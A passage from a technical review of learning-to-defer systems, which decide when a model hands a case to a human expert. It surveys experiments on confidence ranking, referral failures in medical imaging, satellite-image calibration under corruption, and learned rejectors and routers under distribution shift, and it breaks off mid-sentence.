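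Besides the dog specialist described earlier, Jitkrittum and colleagues list noisy labels and distribution shift as situations in which confidence fails. They tested noisy labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, by giving random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 categories. A threshold on a small network's confidence tended to waste deferrals by sending images from these categories to a larger network that had learned no more about them. Rejectors that predicted where the larger network would do better gave higher accuracy at many deferral rates.

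In the experiment, 50 or 75 of the 100 categories had only 50 training images each and the rest had 500, while the test set contained all categories equally. This is a label shift that changes p(y | x) between training and use, so it is not pure covariate shift. The larger network did better on the scarce categories, and a small extra network, trained to predict the difference between the two models' correctness, learned to defer images from those categories. The extra network had little or no advantage over the confidence threshold when every category had the same number of training images, but its advantage became clearer as the number of scarce categories grew.

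### Measuring the ranking on shifted data

Researchers test how well confidence ranks answers by sorting the cases by confidence, keeping the top 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and plotting the error rate on the kept cases (selective risk) against the share kept (coverage). The area under this risk-coverage curve is the average selective risk over all coverages. Liang and colleagues adapted the measure by computing both coverage and selective risk on the shifted distribution, using test sets that mix source inputs with shifted ones. They also report the average over only the lowest coverages, because a hospital may care most about the cases where the model is most confident.

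The area depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the ranking. If the classifier's overall error rate is e, a random ranking has an area of e. A perfect ranking, which puts every right answer above every wrong one, has an area of e + (1 − e)·ln(1 − e). With 40% errors, these areas are 0.40 and 0.09. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, therefore also report a normalised area, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one:

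normalised area = (area − perfect area) / (e − perfect area)

The area under the risk-coverage curve averages over all thresholds, so it shows when confidence no longer ranks correct predictions above errors, but it can't show that a particular threshold is in the wrong place. A test of a working system therefore also needs the coverage and selective risk at the threshold in use. Liang and colleagues left the choice of threshold to later work.

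### Eye photographs from another country

By 2023, there was clear evidence that referring uncertain cases could worsen results on the remaining ones. In *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) used Band and colleagues' Country Shift test, in which models trained on American retina photographs diagnose Indian ones. They referred the most uncertain photographs first and measured diagnostic AUROC on the rest. AUROC is the chance that a diseased eye gets a higher disease score than a healthy one.

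The standard network's AUROC was 0.94 with no referrals, 0.91 on the remaining photographs after it referred half, and 0.82 after it referred 70% and kept only its most confident diagnoses. Referral still improved accuracy, which averaged 0.90 over all referral rates, compared with 0.86 when the model kept every photograph. On American photographs, referral improved both measures. Averaged over all referral rates, accuracy was 0.95, up from 0.89 with no referrals, and the AUROC was 0.91, up from 0.87.

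A better classifier did not solve the problem. A larger network, also trained on unlabelled photographs from both countries, reached an AUROC of 0.95 without referrals but averaged 0.82 across all referral rates. Another method runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Its AUROC was 0.96 without referrals but averaged 0.86, and it fell steeply once referrals passed 10%.

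This happened because the model's confidence was usually low when it missed disease, so those photographs went to the doctor, but often very high when it reported disease in a healthy Indian eye. In some cases, its confidence in these false alarms was higher than for any healthy eye it had diagnosed correctly. As referrals increased, the false alarms made up a growing share of the photographs left to the model.

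One remedy, from the earlier workshop paper *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift*, was to refer the same share of "healthy" and "diseased" diagnoses, starting with the least certain in each group. Srivastava and colleagues found that this raised the average AUROC from 0.87 to 0.96 with the same network and confidence scores. The network's calibration error stayed at 0.10, so the ranking could improve without any change in calibration. They also proved that this method makes accuracy rise steadily with the referral rate, as long as more confident answers are more often right within each predicted group.

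The best method also trained the network on unlabelled target photographs, and penalised it for using features that distinguish one country's images from the other's. It raised the average AUROC to 0.98 and reduced the calibration error to 0.04. On chest X-rays from a second hospital collection, both remedies raised the average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88. In that test, the disease rates changed as well as the inputs, with each disease appearing in 46% to 59% of the training images but 2% to 12% of the target images.

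### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

The broadest recent test, *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, August 2026), trained a simple linear classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers. The encoders themselves were left unchanged. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images and seven from ordinary photographs, while the last used random filters as a baseline. The classifiers sorted images from four collections into 10 to 45 categories, such as types of land use.

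The experimenters then added simulated cloud and shadow, sensor noise, or motion blur to the test images, each at five grades of severity. Cloud covered about 20% of the image at grade 1 and all of it at grade 5. Blur smeared each point over 3 pixels at grade 1 and 21 at grade 5.

| Test images | Mean accuracy, all encoders | Calibration error, satellite-trained | Calibration error, photograph-trained |
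|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Noise, grade 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Noise, grade 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Blur, grade 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Blur, grade 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Almost all the models became overconfident. Under the heaviest cloud, the calibration error averaged about 0.50 across the 16 encoders, which implies an average confidence of roughly 0.65 at an accuracy of 0.15. A confidence threshold that worked on clean images would therefore accept many of the model's wrong answers instead of deferring those cases to a human.

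Lehmann and colleagues also measured how much accuracy rose when the model dropped the least confident 10% of its answers. This gain shrank towards zero as the corruptions became more severe. It fell slightly below zero for the random-filter baseline under cloud and for three satellite-trained encoders under noise, meaning the remaining answers were slightly less accurate than the full set.

Part of this decline is arithmetic. If accuracy is a and the dropped 10% of answers are all wrong, accuracy on the rest is a/0.9, so the gain is at most about 0.11·a. This limit is 9 percentage points on clean images but less than 2 at an accuracy of 0.15. A team that can review only a tenth of the images is therefore unlikely to make such a classifier usable.

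The risk-coverage curves are better evidence that the ranking itself got worse. The excess area over a perfect ranking rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud grade 3 and 0.201 at grade 5. A random ranking would have an excess of about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 at the mean accuracies in the table. As a fraction of those values, the excess rose from roughly 0.26 to 0.51 and then 0.71. These fractions are rough because they use accuracies averaged over encoders and collections, but they suggest that confidence still carried some information at grade 3 about which answers were right.

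Choosing the encoder that was best calibrated on clean images gave almost no protection, because the encoders' rankings by calibration error on clean images and at cloud grade 3 were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.07). One possible reason is that the internal representations of satellite-trained encoders changed less as the images deteriorated, which may have kept the classifier's confidence high. On average, 14% of their answers were wrong despite a confidence above 0.9 and a larger-than-median change in the representation, compared with 6% for photograph-trained encoders. This evidence is correlational, and the least overconfident encoder had a very stable representation.

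Three common remedies did little to help:

- **Temperature scaling** divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The experimenters chose the constant on 400 clean images per collection. At cloud grade 3, the calibration error of the satellite-trained group went from 0.400 to 0.403.
- **Ensembles** averaged the probabilities of five classifiers trained from different random starts. They reduced the calibration error for some encoders and raised it for others. For one encoder, the change was a fall of 0.026 at cloud grade 3 and a rise of 0.027 at grade 5.
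- **A Gaussian-process probe** replaced the linear classifier with one that considers many functions consistent with the training data. It roughly halved overconfidence under severe cloud at similar accuracy, but raised the calibration error on clean images from about 0.036 to 0.108.

The most heavily corrupted images, like the blurred retina photographs described earlier, go beyond covariate shift. Lowering the model's confidence on fully clouded pictures might only shift the errors to a person who can't see any more in them than the model can.

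### Language models

Recent tests of language models show both faults. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. The main test had 500 questions per language, professionally translated from English. Confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

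If each model had to keep its error rate in the African languages within its English error rate, it could answer only 7.6% of the questions on average and would have to defer the rest. This figure is optimistic because Grimbly chose and scored the thresholds on the same answers. Recalibrating confidence separately for each language reduced the calibration error but left the 7.6% unchanged, as expected when the problem is the ranking of answers by confidence.

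The reason for the worse ranking is less clear. When Grimbly compared the African-language questions with only the hardest English ones, chosen so that accuracy matched, the gap in AUROC almost disappeared, because confidence also ranked answers to hard English questions poorly. Matching questions by their difficulty in English left most of the gap, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty. The weak ranking may therefore come from the language itself or from the questions being harder for the model in that language, and a router has the same problem in either case.

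*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for instance to identify what a customer wants. The ten shifted test sets included new subject areas, different class frequencies, requests that none of the options covered and altered option lists, so only some of them resemble covariate shift. Fine-tuning combined with temperature scaling reduced the calibration error under shift from 0.289 to 0.087. Temperature scaling alone did much worse on the satellite images, so fine-tuning may account for most of this reduction.

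The experimenters also used labelled examples from the source and two practice shifts to set thresholds meant to keep the error rate among answered cases to 10%. With a threshold on the highest option probability, the error rate exceeded this limit in 5 to 15 of 27 tests. With a score that also used other signs of uncertainty, it exceeded the limit in 3 to 5. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fits a confidence correction on one set of trivia questions, applies it unchanged to another, and states that it offers no comparable guarantee after the dataset changes.

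### Scores that rank answers better

The usual confidence score is the largest softmax probability (softmax converts a classifier's raw scores into probabilities). Liang and colleagues showed that how this score ranks inputs depends on the scale of the raw scores. Suppose a classifier has four classes, and its top raw score leads the others by 1, 10 and 10 on input A and by 1.5 each on input B. The softmax confidence is 0.73 for A and 0.60 for B. Multiplying all the raw scores by 4 leaves both predictions unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.98 for A and 0.99 for B, which reverses their order. Temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a constant, can therefore change which cases a router defers first when there are more than two classes.

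Their alternative is the margin, the difference between the two highest raw scores. Rescaling the scores multiplies every margin by the same number, so the cases stay in the same order. They tested it with a strong image classifier on ordinary photographs mixed with 19 kinds of corrupted copies. The average selective risk over all coverages was 4.8% with the margin and 5.9% with softmax confidence. Over the most confident tenth of cases, the averages were 0.24% with the margin and 4.5% with softmax confidence.

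However, most of this advantage was present without the shift. On the ordinary photographs alone, the figures for the most confident tenth were 0.16% and 3.2%. In tests on wildlife photographs from new locations and product reviews by new users, the margin and softmax confidence performed about equally well overall.

Heng and Soh started from the question of what an ideal score would be. Let p_c(x) be the distribution of inputs that the classifier gets right and p_w(x) the distribution of those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses, the best way to separate them is to rank inputs by the likelihood ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x). If A is the classifier's overall accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

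p_c(x) / p_w(x) = [ acc_M(x) / (1 − acc_M(x)) ] · [ (1 − A) / A ]

The frequency of x cancels here too. Covariate shift changes only A, so the order of the inputs stays the same, but a practical score has to estimate the ratio from source data.

Softmax confidence gives the ideal ranking if it equals the model's chance of being right on every input. Heng and Soh proved that the margin also gives the ideal ranking if this condition holds and almost all the probability falls on the top two classes. Their own scores don't rely on calibration. One of them compares an input's internal representation with those of training examples. It takes the average log-distance to the nearest examples that the classifier got wrong and subtracts the average log-distance to the nearest ones it got right. A high score means that the input is closer to examples the classifier got right than to ones it got wrong.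 They then add the margin to this score, weighted so that neither dominates.

The tests used a standard photograph collection and six shifted variants, including sketches and corrupted images, with each variant mixed with the original photographs. For a model that matches pictures to text, the average selective risk was 8.4% using softmax confidence, 5.7% using the margin and 5.0% using the combined score. The normalised areas were 0.39, 0.20 and 0.16 respectively. On the original photographs, the combined score matched the margin with 0.1% of the labelled examples, or about one image per class, and did better with more.

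The gain was much smaller on the shifted product reviews, where the best combination reduced the average selective risk from 13.9% to 13.6%. None of these scores uses information about the human, so even a perfect one gives the best deferrals only when the condition in Lemma 4.1 holds.

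## How learned rejectors behave on shifted inputs

Unlike a confidence threshold, a rejector trained on the human's past decisions can account for how well the human does on each kind of case. It therefore needs source data to estimate both the model's accuracy and the human's, and either estimate can be wrong on shifted inputs.

### How a network learns to defer

In the network of Mozannar and Sontag, softmax gives each answer k a share p_k(x) and the extra "defer" output a share p_defer(x), and the shares add up to 1. The system defers when p_defer(x) is at least as large as every other share. The loss on one training case is

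loss = −log p_y(x) − 1{m = y} · log p_defer(x)

The first term raises the share of the correct answer y. The second raises the share for deferring, but only if the expert's answer m was correct. Over many cases with the same input, the average loss is lowest when

p_k(x) = P(y = k | x) / (1 + acc_H(x)) and p_defer(x) = acc_H(x) / (1 + acc_H(x))

Suppose a photograph has a 60% chance of showing disease and the doctor is right on 90% of such photographs. The ideal shares are 0.32 for "disease", 0.21 for "healthy" and 0.47 for "defer", so the doctor gets the case because "defer" has the largest share. All three shares have the same denominator, so picking the largest amounts to comparing 0.90 with 0.60, as the best rule does when there is no penalty for deferring.

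Developers can adjust the deferral rate with a parameter α, which multiplies the first term of the loss on cases where the expert was right. Setting α = 1 leaves the loss unchanged. For example, suppose a photograph has a 95% chance of belonging to the "healthy" class, and a doctor is right 90% of the time whatever the true diagnosis. With α = 1, the network classifies the photograph itself because 0.95 exceeds 0.90. Lowering α to 0.5 reduces the weight on "healthy" to 0.95 × (0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.52, which is below 0.90, so the network defers.

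*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) explains that values of α below 1 encourage the classifier and the expert to divide the work. When Mozannar and Sontag simulated a version of their two-group example, α = 0 raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points over training the parts separately and comparing their confidence, while values of 0.5 and 1 brought no gain.

This specialisation is risky under shift. With α = 0, the classifier learns nothing from the cases the expert got right. If the rejector wrongly keeps a shifted input, the classifier may have to answer a kind of case it has never trained on.

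### Where the source data give no answer

The rejector learns where the model and the expert erred in the source data, but it often has few expert errors to learn from. A doctor who is right on 95% of 2,000 eye photographs makes only 100 errors from which the rejector can learn the doctor's weaknesses, and perhaps none of them involves a rare kind of eye. Mozannar and Sontag's bound on the loss of a jointly trained system reflects this, because one of its terms shrinks only as the number of expert errors grows.

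The training loss does not constrain a rejector's output in regions where the source has no data. For example, two rejectors that agree on every source photograph have the same training loss, even if they disagree on every photograph from a new camera. The network's design and random starting weights, among other things, determine which rejector the developers get.

One version of Mou and colleagues' system trains a separate deferral output for each position in a sequence of cases, so it has no output for positions beyond the longest training sequence. Developers have to add a rule for those positions, such as reusing the last output. When images come from a new camera, the lack of relevant training is harder to notice because the network still produces a deferral score.

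### Shortcuts

A rejector can also learn to defer for the wrong reason. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is about choosing the best algorithm for a problem, divides a predictor's input into core and spurious features. Shortcut learning means relying on the spurious features. During training, these carry information about the target that the core features lack, but in use they no longer do.

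By this definition, the relation between the full input and the target changes, so this isn't pure covariate shift. But a similar failure can occur under pure covariate shift if the rejector uses an easy feature instead of a harder one. Suppose the model is right on 60% of hazy photographs and 95% of clear ones, the doctor is right on 90% of both, and each deferral adds 0.05 to the loss. In the source data, most photographs from a portable camera are hazy, and the rejector learns to defer everything from that camera.

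| Photograph | Best choice | Rejector's choice | Regret per case | Source cases | Target cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable camera, hazy | defer | defer | 0 | 160 | 50 |
| Portable camera, clear | keep | defer | 0.10 | 40 | 450 |
| Fixed camera, hazy | defer | keep | 0.25 | 40 | 250 |
| Fixed camera, clear | keep | keep | 0 | 760 | 250 |

In the source, the rejector's average regret is 0.014, compared with 0.05 for never deferring, so the rejector looks useful. In the target, its average regret is 0.108, higher than the 0.075 for never deferring, so the clinic would do better without it.

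### The glaucoma comparison

In the glaucoma study introduced earlier, Wundram and Baumgartner tested whether learned rejectors are more fragile than uncertainty scores. About 3% of the 101,442 photographs showed glaucoma. A random split put 70% of all the photographs into training, 20% into validation and 10% into testing. All seven methods used the same type of network.

The two learned rejectors had different losses. The joint version used

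loss = −α · log p_y(x) − (1 − α) · log(p_y(x) + p_defer(x))

With α = 1, deferring earns no credit. With α = 0, deferring every photograph reduces the loss to zero. This α is a different parameter from Mozannar and Sontag's. The two-stage version, whose rejector is trained afterwards, used

loss = −log p_y(x) − β · log p_defer(x)

This is Mozannar and Sontag's loss with a constant β in place of the expert's record. By the same algebra as before, the ideal network defers when the likelier diagnosis has a probability of β or less, so in theory this rejector should learn Chow's threshold.

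The other five methods put a threshold on uncertainty. One was the softmax-based measure described earlier. The rest made ten predictions per photograph and measured how much they varied:

- An ensemble used ten networks trained from different random starts.
- SWAG recorded the network's weights at many points during training, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to them and drew ten plausible sets of weights.
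- MC dropout ran one network ten times with random units switched off.
- A Bayesian network learned a distribution over its weights during training and drew ten sets from it.

The experimenters measured each system's balanced accuracy on the photographs it did not defer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on healthy eyes and the accuracy on eyes with glaucoma. If a system defers the photographs it would misclassify, its balanced accuracy should rise with the deferral rate.

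On ordinary test photographs, both learned rejectors deferred mistakes at first, but one got worse once its deferral rate reached about 15%, and the other at about 40%. Small changes in α or β caused large changes in the deferral rate, and as a result few trained models had high rates. Balanced accuracy rose as expected with the softmax score, SWAG and the Bayesian network, but fell steadily with MC dropout.

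The two-stage rejector mostly deferred eyes with glaucoma, whether or not the classifier had diagnosed them correctly. Wundram and Baumgartner call this a shortcut. The eyes with glaucoma that it does not defer matter more, because no doctor checks the classifier's diagnosis. Suppose there are 300 eyes with glaucoma and the classifier recognises 132 of them. If the rejector defers 100 of the 132, the classifier recognises only 32 of the remaining 200, and 168 patients go home with a wrong all-clear.

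Blur changed the results little, but noise worsened them more. As the two-stage rejector deferred more of the noisy photographs, balanced accuracy on the rest fell at every step, which means the rejector was deferring cases the classifier had classified correctly. Lowering the deferral penalty sometimes reduced the joint rejector's deferral rate. SWAG gave the best results on the corrupted photographs, and MC dropout was the worst of the uncertainty methods. Under noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still behaved as expected.

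Thresholds for the uncertainty methods were also hard to set. Most of the scores were close to zero, and a small change in the threshold could defer everything. Useful thresholds for the Bayesian network differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

The study is good evidence that these two learned rejectors work poorly, but weaker evidence that shift was the reason, because both had already failed on ordinary photographs. Oversampling may have contributed to those earlier failures, since the experimenters showed the networks glaucoma about as often as healthy eyes during training, and the ordinary test photographs had a very different mix of diagnoses. The study also covers only one dataset, two learned methods and artificial corruption. Because neither learned method used doctors' answers, it doesn't test whether what a rejector learns about the human's strengths still holds after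 a shift.

Wundram and Baumgartner argue that uncertainty methods can't learn deferral shortcuts, because their training doesn't depend on how the system will use the uncertainty. But the classifier can still learn shortcuts in diagnosis, and its confidence may be high for the wrong reason. The confident false alarms on Indian eyes described earlier came from a system with no learned rejector.

The table gives the figures behind the decision, mentioned earlier, not to test deferral on photographs from a new camera.

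| Method | AUROC, original photographs | Glaucoma recognised | AUROC, new camera | Glaucoma recognised, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.810 | 53.2% | 0.411 | 4.2% |
| Ensemble | 0.852 | 49.4% | 0.532 | 4.2% |
| SWAG | 0.838 | 70.5% | 0.583 | 70.8% |
| MC dropout | 0.827 | 64.6% | 0.575 | 29.2% |
| Bayesian network | 0.799 | 39.0% | 0.606 | 16.7% |
| Learned, joint | 0.836 | 64.3% | 0.567 | 58.3% |
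| Learned, two-stage | 0.818 | 44.2% | 0.569 | 0% |

SWAG still recognised most glaucoma but was right on only 21.4% of healthy eyes. The percentages in the last column are all consistent with a sample of 24 eyes with glaucoma, so differences between methods in that column mean little.

### Post-hoc estimators

One reply to such failures is to leave the classifier alone and train a small rejector afterwards to estimate the human's advantage directly. For each case in a held-out sample, Jitkrittum and colleagues compute

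z = 1{m = y} − 1{h(x) = y}

The target z is 1 if only the human is right, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 otherwise. Its average at x is acc_H(x) − acc_M(x), the quantity used in the best rule. A small network g learns to predict z, and the system defers when g(x) exceeds the charge c, so c can be changed without retraining. Two variants instead predict probabilities reported by the second model, which a human reviewer usually doesn't provide.

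Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that the rejector's regret is at most twice the root-mean-square error of g:

regret ≤ 2 · √E[ (g(x) − (acc_H(x) − acc_M(x)))² ]

The bound holds in the target only if the error is averaged over target cases, where it can be much larger, as the routine-and-rare example showed.

Their rejector is also limited because it receives only the classifier's output probabilities. If a clear photograph and a corrupted one produce the same probabilities, it must treat them alike. In a version of the dog-specialist experiment where the specialist was trained on 8% of the other pictures, the rejector overfitted its training sample and did badly on new pictures, even though it had only two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units.

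Post-hoc rejectors did help in the label-shift experiment described earlier, but Jitkrittum and colleagues left out-of-distribution inputs to future work.

### Density-ratio losses

Soen and colleagues proposed another way to train a post-hoc rejector. It learns a score s(x) that separates the two reweighted versions of the data described earlier, one favouring the model and the other the expert. With squared loss, and in the limit where a wrong answer gets no weight, the best score is

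s(x) = (acc_M(x) − acc_H(x)) / (acc_M(x) + acc_H(x))

The system defers the cases with the lowest scores. Developers can change the deferral rate by moving the cutoff, which avoids one of the difficulties in the glaucoma study.

The score s doesn't always rank cases by how much the expert would help. If the model is right on 60% of one kind of case and the expert on 90%, s is −0.2 and deferring gains 30 percentage points. If they are right on 20% and 30% of another kind, s is still −0.2, but deferring gains only 10 points. Soen and colleagues proved that suitable settings recover the best rule for a given charge when every error has the same penalty, but those settings depend on the charge.

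In their experiments on ordinary photographs and medical images, the expert was usually a larger network. They degraded the classifiers' training data by adding wrong labels, making some categories scarce or, for the expert only, limiting the data to a narrow speciality. The new method was usually best or second best. The direct estimate of z did better than the new method in two settings but failed badly on images of colon tissue when the expert was a specialist.

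In every experiment by Soen and colleagues, the rejector's training sample and the test set were both clean, so their description of the method as robust does not cover shifted inputs. Their results are closer to what a clinic might expect if it refitted the rejector on new, labelled cases from the target.

### Distance-aware rejectors

A rejector can also estimate how unfamiliar an input is and trust its map less far from the source data. Pearson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this idea under shift. The method gives each case a familiarity score d(x), close to 1 for inputs like the source data and close to 0 for unfamiliar ones. It multiplies the classifier's raw scores by d(x), so its confidence in a two-class problem falls towards 50% on unfamiliar inputs. For the expert, it computes

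adjusted score = d(x) · estimated score + (1 − d(x)) · average score

The scores are log-odds of being right, and the average comes from the expert's source record. If the rejector estimates that an expert is 98% accurate on a case, but the expert's overall accuracy is 85%, the adjusted estimate is 98% when d = 1, about 94% when d = 0.5 and 85% when d = 0. This gives the undefined part of the map a reasonable default, as long as the expert is about as accurate on unfamiliar cases as on source cases.

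The test used bank account applications that a separate model had flagged as possible fraud. The applications were synthetic but based on real ones. Pearson added noise to 20% of the test cases and simulated the experts' decisions. At the highest setting, the noise had a standard deviation of 2 on standardised numerical features and changed categories with probability 0.5. The table gives the average cost of errors per 100 applications when five experts handle 40% of them. Missing a fraud costs 1 and a false alarm costs 0.056.

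| Noise | Distance-aware deferral | Plain learned deferral | Simple rejection | Random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features only | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Categories only | 4.80 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
| Low, all features | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Medium, all features | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High, all features | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

Simple rejection defers the cases least like the source data and ignores differences between experts. In a larger set of tests, it beat plain learned deferral about 78% of the time at medium and high noise. At the lower noise settings, with 40% or 50% of cases deferred, plain learned deferral won about 94% of the time. Using knowledge of the experts therefore helped near the source data but could make results worse far from it.

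The distance-aware version had a lower average cost than both in every row, though with numerical noise the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. A conformal rejector, which sends unfamiliar cases straight to a person, did even better at medium and high noise.

These results favour distance-aware deferral, but the setting suited it because the noisy cases were easy to identify and the experts had enough capacity to take all of them. The experts were also simulated, so the results don't show how a real fraud analyst would handle a scrambled application.

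### Real readers and unfamiliar tasks

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested learned rejectors on 324 chest X-rays read by up to ten radiologists, with and without AI assistance. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of diagnoses and the radiologists alone on 91.9%. The best ordinary learned rejector also reached 92.0%, so routing gained nothing over the AI alone. Sun and colleagues suspect overfitting to the small dataset.

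Adding a third option, deferral to a radiologist who sees the AI's suggestion, raised accuracy to 97.5% with 38.2% of cases deferred. A rejector whose only input was the disease in question did as well as any other, and adding general image features made it worse. Without image features, a rejector can learn one choice per disease but can't route an unusual X-ray differently.

The study repeated its tests on 20 random splits of the same data, without a shift. Different combinations of radiologists had read each image, so the study pooled their answers. Pooling can misstate the loss from deferring to any one radiologist.

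Researchers have run more tests under shift on routers that choose between language models than on routers that choose between a model and a human. The two problems are similar because both routers must predict which option will do better on an unfamiliar input. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested routers on three tasks absent from their training data. Always using the largest model scored 64.5% on average, while two learned routers, RouterDC and GraphRouter, scored 44.6% and 52.5%. On one question-answering task, both did worse than always using the smallest model. The paper's own router, which was trained only on the result of the model it chose for each input, averaged 66.1%.

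*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that no router it tested beat the best single model on out-of-distribution queries when cost didn't matter. To beat that model, a router must find the queries where it fails and a usually weaker model succeeds. A rejector has the same difficulty when the human is better overall and the model is better only on certain cases.

Other learned routers have held up better. In *VL-RouterBench* (2025), which covers models that process images and text, RouterDC's combined accuracy and cost score fell only from 73.3 on familiar datasets to 68.9 on three new ones. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on the new task.

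The router in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) comes closer to human deferral, since it decides whether a software agent should carry out an action, ask a person or refuse. After training on eight services, it chose correctly in 85.4% of cases on an unseen email service, compared with 80.8% for the best general-purpose model tested. The new service had its own tools and risks, such as forwarding mail outside the organisation. But the router had to identify actions that needed a person's approval, which doesn't require estimating whether that person would be right. Yu and colleagues' tests on rivers absent from the training data, discussed later, compare the model with a reviewer.

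## When an unreliable rejector should defer more

When developers cannot trust a rejector, they should send more cases to people if the unreliability lowers the model's expected accuracy enough to make the human the better choice. Uncertainty alone is not a reason to defer, and some unreliable rejectors should defer less.

### Uncertainty and expected accuracy

The rule of Soen and colleagues compares the model's expected loss with the expert's. When the model's accuracy is uncertain, its expected loss is an average over the possible accuracies, so only their mean affects the decision. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs from a new camera, a doctor is right on 90% of them, and each deferral carries a charge of 0.02. The model is equally likely to be right on 98% or 82% of the photographs. Its expected accuracy is 90%, so it should keep them all, just as it should if the developers knew its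 accuracy was 90%.

However, the same camera affects every photograph, so the model would make either 20 mistakes or 180, while the doctor would make about 100. A clinic that could not cope with 180 mistakes might reasonably pay for the doctor. Its developers could build this risk aversion into the loss by penalizing large batches of errors more heavily.

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, split a predictor's expected loss T(x) into two parts:

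T(x) = A(x) + E(x)

A(x) is the loss that would remain if the predictor knew the true probabilities, and E(x) is the extra loss from having too little training data. In an invented example, 70% of photographs of one kind show disease, and the developers know this from thousands of cases. They have few cases of a second kind and think its disease rate is equally likely to be 40% or 100%, which also averages 70%. "Disease" is the better answer for both kinds and has a 30% chance of being wrong.

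| | Familiar photographs | Unfamiliar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with full knowledge, A | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Extra loss from lack of data, E | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total expected loss, T | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A risk-neutral rule uses T and treats both kinds alike. Franc and Paplham also derive a rule that abstains when E exceeds a set cost. With a cost of 0.05, it would reject only the unfamiliar photographs. The rule is useful for finding inputs on which more training data would help, but it ignores the human's accuracy. If the doctor is right on 65% of the unfamiliar photographs, deferring them raises the error rate from 30% to 35%. The clinic might accept the extra errors for a while if it could later confirm the diagnoses and train the model on them.

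### Why high estimates should usually come down

If the rejector estimates the model's accuracy at 97%, the true accuracy can be at most 3 percentage points higher, but it can be far lower. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the estimate still holds for the new camera and a 20% chance that the model now does no better than guessing between two diagnoses. The model's expected accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.876. The doctor's accuracy minus the charge is 0.88, so the photographs should go to the doctor. The same is true whenever the chance that the model is guessing exceeds about 19%.

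A wider margin of error can lower the centre of a high estimate's range, because the range cannot go above 100%. If developers widen the margin from 2 points to 20, an estimate of 96% becomes a range from 76% to 100%, centred on 88%. An estimate of 70% becomes a range from 50% to 90%, still centred on 70%. A system mostly gives the model cases with high estimates, so correcting the estimates tends to move cases from the model to the human.

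The human's estimated accuracy may need the same correction. On unfamiliar inputs, Pearson's distance-aware method moves this estimate towards the human's average accuracy. If the model's and the human's estimates fall by the same amount, the routing decision doesn't change.

Routing also selects for overestimates. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the best of several noisy estimates tends to disappoint because it often ranks first partly through a lucky error. A router makes such a choice on every case. In a simple example, the model and the human are both right on 80% of every kind of case, and deferral carries no penalty. The errors in their estimated accuracy are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 8 points for the model and 2 for the human. On the cases the model keeps, its estimated accuracy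 averages about 86%, which is 6 points too high. On the deferred cases, the human's estimate averages only 0.4 points too high. The overestimation is therefore mostly on the cases the model keeps, which no person checks.

The overestimate can be very large. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no method could do better than random assignment at getting refugees into work. They tested a common approach, which is to predict each person's employment in each city, choose the assignments with the best predictions and then use predictions to measure the gain. The estimated gain was about 60%. In their theoretical examples, training separate models for choosing and measuring did not solve the problem, because both models can be biased in the same way where data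 are sparse, and a new policy may send many more cases there.

A clinic that measures the benefit of routing with its rejector's own estimates risks the same mistake. Inverse probability weighting is safer, but it requires the clinic to assign some cases to the model or the doctor at random. Developers score the routing rule only on cases where the random assignment matches the rule's choice, and give more weight to cases whose assignment was less likely. This shows how well the doctor does on cases the rule would defer and how well the model does on the rest, without relying on predictions of how well either would do.

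### Choosing between two intervals

Developers may not know how likely an estimate is to be wrong, and may know only a range for each accuracy. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, compares two rules for choosing between treatments under this kind of uncertainty. The worst-case rule, or maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is better. Minimax regret is to choose the option whose largest possible loss relative to the other is smaller.

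Applied to routing, let the model's accuracy lie between L_M and U_M, and the human's between L_H and U_H. Keeping a case is most costly if the model is at its worst and the human at their best, and deferring is most costly in the opposite situation:

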